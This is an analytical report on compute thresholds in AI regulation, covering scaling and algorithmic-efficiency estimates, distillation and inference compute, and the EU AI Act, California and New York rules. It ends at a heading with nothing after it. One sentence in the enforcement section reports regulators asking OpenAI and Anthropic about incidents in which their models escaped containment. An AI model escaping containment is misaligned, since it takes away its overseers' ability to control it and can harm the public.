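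These figures depend on which models a researcher includes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns that the range of models in a sample affects any correlation, since capability rises with both compute and release date. A sample that runs from GPT-2 to GPT-5 will show a strong relation with almost any method. Within a narrower group, other differences between models matter more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained 32% of the differences in score across all the models and 45% among those from major developers.

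The regression implies that ten times the compute would raise a model's score on the test from 50% to about 69%. But even after adjustment for release date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. A model at the 90th percentile trained with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore match one at the 10th percentile from the same company trained with 10^25 FLOP. The corresponding ratio for mathematics was 186.

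Regulators need to know how good a model of a given size could be, so averages may be the wrong statistic for them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this ceiling from about 7,000 model versions. It defines the ceiling as the score that only 2% of post-trained models would exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute (the compute used in the first large training run). At 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling was 42% on GPQA, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 83% on an instruction-following test. The ceiling after post-training rose much more consistently with compute than the scores of models fresh from pre-training, some of which did worse than smaller models.

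Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the ceiling is stable over time. They fitted it to the models of one period and checked how many models of the next period exceeded it. On four of the six tests, the share was within two percentage points of what they expected, while the mathematics ceiling kept rising. The four stable results offer only limited reassurance for compute thresholds, because most of the periods lasted just three months. A ceiling that drifts slowly could pass each check and still be badly out of date after two years.

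All these comparisons leave out some of the most capable models. Denain's trends omit o1 and many other leading models because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. The forum post lacks o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 for the same reason. According to a reply under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. In November 2026, the two models at the top of the Index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were both closed. The published relation between compute and capability therefore comes mainly from open models and older closed ones. A regulator with the legal power to demand compute figures could check whether it also holds for the leading closed models.

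### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, although the exact numbers are uncertain. This was a departure for OpenAI, which had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

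GPT-5 was nevertheless the better model, scoring 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale to GPT-4.5's 2.09. Matching it by adding compute alone would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute, based on their average for the Llama families. The multiple ranges from 16 to about 100, depending on the family used.

GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performed at least as well as scaling trends predicted. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, compares it with a trend line drawn through eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New methods of training models to reason then made post-training much more productive, which gave OpenAI a cheaper way to improve performance than scaling up pre-training. In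 an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million.

Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception to the growth in training compute between flagship models. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly, and developing new post-training methods on a smaller model took less time and fewer experiments. Once post-training makes up a large share of total training compute, developers can no longer triple post-training compute cheaply, so Epoch AI predicted that the next flagship model would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

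The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. Counting all of a developer's research compute might have ranked the two models correctly, though it would have given little information about either one individually.

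### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, which compounds to a factor of about 20,000 over nine years. They studied 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. The transformer, the model design behind nearly all current language models, accounted for a factor of about seven, equivalent to almost two years of progress.

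Ho and colleagues' 2025 study put the fall at about sixfold a year. They wrote the relation between capability and compute as

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k describes how much capability extra compute adds, and b describes the quality of the algorithms and data. k was estimated from the Llama families and then used to calculate b for other leading models. On average, k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 from one year's leading models to the next year's. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

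Small errors in k have large effects on this result, because k is in the exponent. The estimated saving was fivefold a year using the original Llama models, fourfold using Llama 2, and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. The plausible range across all three families was 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to discard it.

The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each capability level it studies, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold fall in the compute needed each year. An average that gave more weight to the levels the author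 trusted was about 60-fold.

| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5–64× (later recalculation) |
| Ho and colleagues | leading models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, cheapest model at each level | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |

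Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's author wanted to measure catch-up, which is how quickly others can cheaply reach a capability that was first reached at great expense. Latecomers know that the capability is achievable, and they can train on the output of the first model to have it. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to measure how much the leaders' own methods had improved. Catch-up is the more relevant rate for a compute threshold because the regulator needs to know when a dangerous capability will be available below the limit.

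The catch-up estimate is also the least reliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists results ranging from a twofold fall at one capability level to a 30,000-fold fall at another, and some of its trend lines pass through only two or three models. A commenter objected that two models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were inflating the average. When the author removed both, the average dropped from 60-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter's other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers of later models may have tuned them more closely to popular tests, and models that reason at length use more compute on each answer, which the training figure leaves out. Even so, the commenter forecast a fall of about 13-fold at one capability level over the following year.

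Nobody is sure what causes these savings. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better training data, often written or filtered by other models. Some improvements also save more compute in larger runs, which a single yearly rate doesn't show. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), an older design called the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower, more difficult level. Those experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to a run of 10^25 FLOP means extrapolating over seven orders of magnitude.

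Epoch AI's best guess is that, once post-training is included, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. This estimate is too uncertain to justify an automatic formula for lowering a compute threshold, but it is strong evidence against leaving a threshold unchanged for years.

### What a threshold is worth after two years

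Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP to acquire some dangerous capability on the day a law takes effect. If the required compute then falls by the same factor each year, dividing by that factor twice gives the requirement two years later. The table below shows that requirement, how long the run would take on the 750 H100s that the US licence limit allows, under the same assumptions as before, and what it would cost. The cost is based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and ignores any change in chip prices.

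| Yearly fall | Compute needed after two years | Time on 750 H100s | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10^25 FLOP | 390 days | $7 million |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 43 days | $780,000 |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 11 days | $190,000 |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.5 days | $27,000 |

At any of these rates, the compute needed for the capability eventually falls well below the threshold. A tenfold safety margin of the kind Heim and Koessler suggested would last about 25 months at threefold a year, 15 months at sixfold and 10 months at 16-fold.

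The regulator could lower the limit to keep up, but at the sixfold rate the limit would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP within two years. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is small by current standards, takes more than twice that much compute to train. The limit would then cover many ordinary models as well as the dangerous ones.

This calculation assumes that one rate applies to every capability and every size of run. If much of the saving comes from distillation, it also assumes that a stronger model exists for others to copy. A country or company that kept the first dangerous model secret would slow the decay but could not prevent others from finding better methods independently.

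### Capability added after the first training run

The efficiency estimates mix many changes. The reason a compute count misses capability is easier to see when a developer keeps the same base model and changes only one part of the process. An essay that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind collects several such cases.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward when it does well. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, starting from an existing base model. The model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. This extra training took about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. A 20% increase in total training compute could easily leave a model on the same side of a legal limit on compute.

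OpenAI's o1 is a similar but less certain case. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o using less than 10% more training compute. In its strongest setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on MATH Level 5, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Some of the gain came from longer reasoning when the model ran, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training.

Reinforcement learning may not remain a small part of training compute. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reinforcement learning becomes a large part of the total, a rule that counts all training compute will still cover it, but calculating the total from hardware will be harder. A commenter on the forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater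 task length (kind of)* estimated that chips reach about 12% of their top speed while a large model generates its practice answers, compared with the usual 40% in pre-training. An inspector who assumed 40% throughout would overestimate the operations in that phase more than threefold.

A model can reason for longer at inference without further training. It can write out more intermediate steps, or produce many answers and have a checking procedure choose one. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and the checker always recognises a correct answer. The model then has about a 40% chance of solving the problem within ten attempts, and a more than 99% chance within a hundred. In practice, attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes and checkers make errors, so the gains are usually smaller.

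Users can run Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended reasoning. According to a comment under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, it scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. A threshold based on training compute does not distinguish between the two modes.

Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more compute at inference. This is an illustration rather than a measured result. A hundredfold reduction is plausible for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and code, but much less plausible for tasks where the only test is a slow laboratory experiment.

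A distilled model's training compute omits the compute spent on the larger model it learned from. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT and to generate the outputs that DistilBERT copied. Meta also used distillation to train its smaller Llama 4 models, with help from a much larger model, Behemoth. Training data written by another model raises a similar problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Lawmakers have differed on whether to count this compute.

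Tools are the hardest addition to express in FLOP. Giving a model a web browser, a place to run code and a program that lets it work through long tasks adds no training compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without them, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming. The owner can also add tools years after training, long after any decision based on a compute count.

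### Adding the logarithms of training and inference compute

Inference matters a great deal to capability, but a regulator can't account for it by simply adding its operations to the training count, because the total would hardly change however long the model reasoned. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If it makes a hundred attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens in each, it performs 1.4 × 10^17 operations. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took 45 million times as many.

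Logarithms avoid this problem. Test scores tend to rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute over the middle of their range, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe the same pattern for inference compute. That suggests an index of this form:

index = log₁₀(training FLOP) + w × log₁₀(inference FLOP per task)

The weight w sets how much an increase in inference compute counts relative to the same proportional increase in training compute. If w is 1, a hundredfold increase in either counts the same, which would fit Ansari's example.

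GPT-4o and o1 allow a rough test. On Denain's trend, the 29-point difference between them on GPQA Diamond corresponds to about 2.4 tenfold increases in training compute, or 260 times as much. The 45-point difference on MATH Level 5 corresponds to about 440 times as much. Extra training compute of under 10% explains almost none of this, so the inference term would have to account for the rest. On GPQA Diamond, w would be about 2.4 if o1 used ten times as much compute per question as GPT-4o, and 1.2 if it used a hundred times as much. The value of w can't be determined without OpenAI's figures for compute per question.

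The main difficulty would remain even with better data. OpenAI trained o1 to make use of long reasoning, so GPT-4o would gain less from the same amount of inference compute, but the index would credit both models equally. The formula also implies that inference can replace any amount of training. With w equal to 1, a model trained with 10^20 FLOP and given a million times more inference would rank alongside one trained with 10^26. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that the best use of inference compute depends on the base model's ability and the task's difficulty, and that weak early models produced answers too poor to make generating more of them worthwhile. They also mention an earlier formula that extends scaling laws to inference, but its creators had not fitted it to data.

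An index like this could still help compare similar models under stated conditions. It would be a poor basis for a threshold, because users decide how much inference compute to use only after training ends.

### Who leads and what is dangerous

Training compute could be a good guide to which models are strongest at a given time but useless for marking a fixed level of danger. Mertens and colleagues found evidence for both claims in the same data. They attributed 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. But the training compute of the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on their test, after correction for guessing, fell from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21, a factor of about 50. When they included small developers, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

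The finding about leaders probably overstates the role of compute. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of their sample, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so the comparison starts too low and probably exaggerates the growth in compute at the top. It also stops just before GPT-5. Ho and colleagues, whose data run to November 2025, found that leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better algorithms and data alone would have added about 0.3. By their figures, compute accounted for a little less than half of the recent progress.

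A regulator who only wants to find the leaders can let the threshold move with the largest training run, as in the rule that sets it at a tenth of the current maximum. This avoids having to estimate algorithmic efficiency, but it fails if the best models are no longer among the largest. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that most of the best models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute of the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run grows 56-fold in two and a half years, so a threshold at a tenth of it would have reached more than five times GPT-4's compute, which is more than most of the best models used.

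## Training-compute thresholds in law: what they count and whom they catch

Lawmakers have adopted fixed thresholds that change only when someone amends them. The European Union's negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, and California and New York chose 10^26. Which models a threshold covers depends on how the law counts compute, and the EU's counting rules are the most detailed.

### How the European presumption works

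Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it classes any model that has them as posing systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission will base its enforcement of the rule on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), but these do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

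A provider estimates the total training compute before it starts the large pre-training run, since it has to allocate the chips by then. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how it arrived at it. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep counting. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after pre-training starts, including updates after release, as work on the same model. A model that starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore cross the threshold a year later through further training, and renaming the new version does not reset the count.

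The provider may contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for exemption, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they address. The duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the provider's arguments, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The Commission also expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP should become easier to exempt each year, although the presumption still covers it.

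The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. This lets the EU include models that a compute threshold alone would wrongly exclude. But the Act covers only models that a company places on the EU market, which the Commission extends to models used internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model used only within a company's research department may therefore escape the rule, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

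### What goes into the total

Under the Act's preamble, providers should count the computation used for all activities meant to improve a model before deployment. The Commission derived a general rule from this provision: compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities. It also gave examples and expects to revise the list of exclusions as methods change.

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Need not count |
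|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training the larger model from which a distilled model learns |
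| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Under the general rule, the compute used to generate practice answers during reinforcement learning, a phase that was growing quickly in 2025, should count too. Heim and Koessler had wanted regulators to count only the first large run. The Commission's wider count partly addresses the objection that post-training escapes a compute threshold, but it still omits the compute used to run the model after deployment.

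Distillation is harder to handle. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were written by a private model with 405 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the data takes 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold, because the compute that trained the large model does not count. If somebody had already published the trillion tokens, the total would be 7.2 × 10^23. If the large model's training did count, even a very weak model distilled from it would exceed the threshold.

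Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that any such definition encourages developers to find training methods that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. They add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published their study in October 2025 in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Heim is one of the study's four authors.

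### One estimate, worked both ways

Providers may choose how to estimate the total, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. The Commission describes two methods, both covered in the first section. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The architecture method uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token.

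Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. It reported that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 30.84 million H100-hours with the chips running at roughly 40% of their top speed.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware, 40% of top speed | 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
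| Hardware, 50% of top speed | 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.5 | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR also arrived at about 3.8 × 10^25. Both methods put the model well over the European threshold. The 50% row uses the share of top speed that the Commission assumes in its worked examples, and in that row the two methods differ by slightly more than the permitted error. Chip-hours are easy to count, but the share of top speed is often a guess, and the whole hardware estimate scales with it.

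The error margin matters more for models near the threshold. A provider who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission could allow for this by setting a lower reporting threshold of about 7.7 × 10^24, but it has instead asked providers below the current threshold to monitor their compute use closely.

The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of the bit length of the numbers, unlike the TPP measure in US export law. A provider that trains in 8-bit arithmetic therefore has to enter the chip's 8-bit speed in the hardware formula. If it used H100s and entered their 16-bit speed instead, it would report half the true total.

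### The lower figure and modified models

The Commission needed a second number because the Act defines a general-purpose model only in words, as one that displays "significant generality" and performs a wide range of tasks competently. Its indicator is 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. Providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A working paper had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

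The Commission accepts that the indicator can be wrong in either direction. It does not treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as general-purpose if the model can only transcribe speech, but it does include an exceptionally versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission set its threshold at 10^23 FLOP, which it considers the compute typically needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Its eight sample models show that compute and parameter count are only loosely connected. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and is the only one below the threshold. A model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

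The Commission regards a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of that threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that adapts one of the largest models is therefore less likely to count as a provider if it knows or can estimate the original total.

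The one-third rule currently applies to very few modifications. When the guidelines were still a draft, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, knew of no existing modification large enough to trigger systemic-risk duties. The rule would also miss some important changes. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero greatly improved the base model's mathematics but used only about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. If another company had done that work, the rule would not have made it a provider. The Commission says the rule is mainly forward-looking and may change.

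### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. Companies that trained or planned to train a model with more compute than that had to tell the federal government about their plans, security measures and safety test results. The order also covered computing clusters in a single location with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The Department of Commerce could replace these interim figures, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before reporting had become routine.

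California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, kept the threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but the text does not mention synthetic data. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those above a revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework. Developers calculate the compute total themselves, and SB 53 does not require them to report it to the state.

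New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required a model's compute to cost more than $100 million. It separately covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, without adding the large model's compute to the small model's total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no distillation provision.

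Both American definitions cover integer operations as well as floating-point ones (arithmetic on decimal numbers). The European text mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer who managed to train a model in integer arithmetic could argue that the threshold did not apply. The developer of a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, such as Llama 3.1 405B, has the heaviest duties in Europe and none under the two state laws.

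### How many models cross the lines

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the European one already covered more than that in 2025.

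Far fewer models exceed 10^26 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, they include xAI's Grok 3 and probably GPT-4.5, since GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5, so it could be above or below the American threshold of 10^26. That threshold may therefore cover an older, weaker model and leave out its successor.

All these counts are estimates for the leading closed models. Digital Magazin notes that their developers have not officially published exact totals. The Commission may know more from notifications, but outsiders cannot tell how many models are close to the threshold or whether providers have counted correctly.

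The AI Office has few people to examine what it receives. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the office's evaluation unit at 36 shortly before the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Epoch AI's mid-2025 count alone comes to nearly one model per person, and each model needs repeated attention because the duties last as long as the model does.

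### Who checks the count

The provider estimates the compute total it reports to the Commission, using a method it chooses. The guidelines require the provider to document its assumptions but do not require an outside audit. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reporting a false total is therefore risky for the provider if someone has reason to doubt it.

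Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both a hardware and an architecture estimate, so that the AI Office can compare them. This should expose careless mistakes, such as an unrealistic figure for the share of its top speed the hardware reached. The comparison is weaker against fraud, because the provider supplies the figures for both formulas and can adjust them to agree.

Their second check is to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. But efficiency varies widely even among models with honestly reported compute, by about 41-fold in the comparison by Mertens and colleagues, so this check would catch only gross understatement. A provider that reported a tenth of its true total could pass for an efficient one.

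The third recommendation, protected channels for whistleblowers, is the one already in use. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has launched a tool for reporting suspected violations. An engineer can report that a company left a training phase out of its total, which neither formula would show. Erben and colleagues also consider records from cloud companies, which could confirm how many chips a customer used, but they find no clear legal authority under the Act to demand these records. They expect comprehensive verification to remain out of reach without new laws or international agreements.

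The AI Office's first enforcement steps have concerned matters other than training compute. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment, with questions from the scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These priorities are reasonable for a small office, but they leave it relying on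 providers to report their compute totals accurately.

### When a developer knows

The two-week notification deadline runs from when a provider knows that its model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate, from limited public information and informal conversations with employees of AI companies, that a developer is sufficiently certain of this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They recommend a first notice somewhat earlier, once the developer has settled its allocation of chips, typically three to four weeks before training.

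The regulator learns from an early notice that a large model is coming, but learns little about its dangers because the model does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues therefore want a fuller report after training and another once the model is final. The first notice would give the number and type of chips, the planned duration, the expected share of the chips' top speed and the basic design, which is enough to recalculate the total training compute. They concede that the schedule assumes a distinct training run. A company that trains continuously, or in many stages, has no obvious date for sending the first notice.

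### Raising or lowering the line

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. California's procedure is slower because only the legislature can change the definitions. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend changes each year.

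The 10^25 threshold appears to be still in force, though the Commission has considered changing it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the priorities. Bertuzzi reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU's first substantive amendment of the Act entered into force in July, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models continued as planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools as the main changes. The Commission's November account of the scientific panel's work does not mention the threshold.

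If the Commission does act, it first has to decide whether the threshold should keep identifying the most advanced models, which means raising it, or keep marking a fixed level of danger, which means lowering it. Bertuzzi describes the current threshold as based on the technology of two and a half years before April 2026, and the growth rates in the previous section show how far the thresholds needed for these two purposes have diverged since then.

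| Aim | Assumed change | Equivalent of 10^25 FLOP after 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the largest runs | fivefold growth a year | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| Follow a fixed capability, slow estimate | threefold fall a year | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| Follow a fixed capability, middle estimate | sixfold fall a year | 1.1 × 10^23 |

On the middle estimate, the two aims now require thresholds about 5,000 times apart. The lower threshold would nearly coincide with the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models, so the duties meant for the most advanced models would apply to almost every general-purpose model. Most of these would be harmless, and a unit of 36 people could not examine them all.

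Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would review it twice a year, considering how many models it covers, what recent models can do and how quickly algorithms are improving. They also suggest automatically setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which would equal 10^26 only if that run used 10^27 FLOP. Since most outsiders can't afford efficiency experiments, they ask whether regulators should pay for some.

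The Act's wording favours raising the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model that led the field in 2023 no longer meets that definition. But if that model could help somebody make a weapon in 2023, it still can, unless society's defences have improved since. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) objects to FLOP thresholds altogether, because they depart from technological neutrality and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Raising the threshold would not resolve that objection, since a model like GPT-5 can lead the field with less compute than its predecessor.

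Raising the threshold would free some open-source developers from most documentation requirements as well as the systemic-risk duties. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from those requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. With the threshold at 10^26, the developer of an open model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer have to prepare a technical file for the AI Office, even though nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

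The Commission could make up for this by individually designating dangerous models below the line, which Erben and colleagues see as the Act's safeguard against an imperfect threshold. That makes 10^26 defensible as the threshold for the automatic presumption, and it would make better use of 36 people than 10^25 would. It would also require the AI Office to look for models whose providers no longer have to notify it, and to judge them by evidence other than compute.

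## Test results, company size, spending and reach as alternatives

The AI Act already lists evidence other than compute. When the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it has to look at test results, the size of the model and its dataset, the estimated cost and energy use of training, and the number of businesses and people using the model. American state lawmakers have also used the size of the developer.

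In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise lawmakers to start from a rule's purpose. A rule meant to spare start-ups can use revenue or staff numbers, one meant to prevent misuse can use test results, and one meant to prevent large-scale disruption can use the number of users. Lawmakers then have to ask when the figure becomes available, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it.

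| Signal | What it indicates | Available | Who can check it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of the training effort | Before training | Computing provider | Misses small, efficient models |
| Capability tests | What a model did under test conditions | After training | Anyone with access to the model | Misses abilities that the test did not bring out |
| Revenue or research spending | A company's resources | Before training | Auditors | Misses small developers |
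| Reach | Scale of impact | After release | Mainly the provider | Misses dangerous models with few users |

### The case for capability tests

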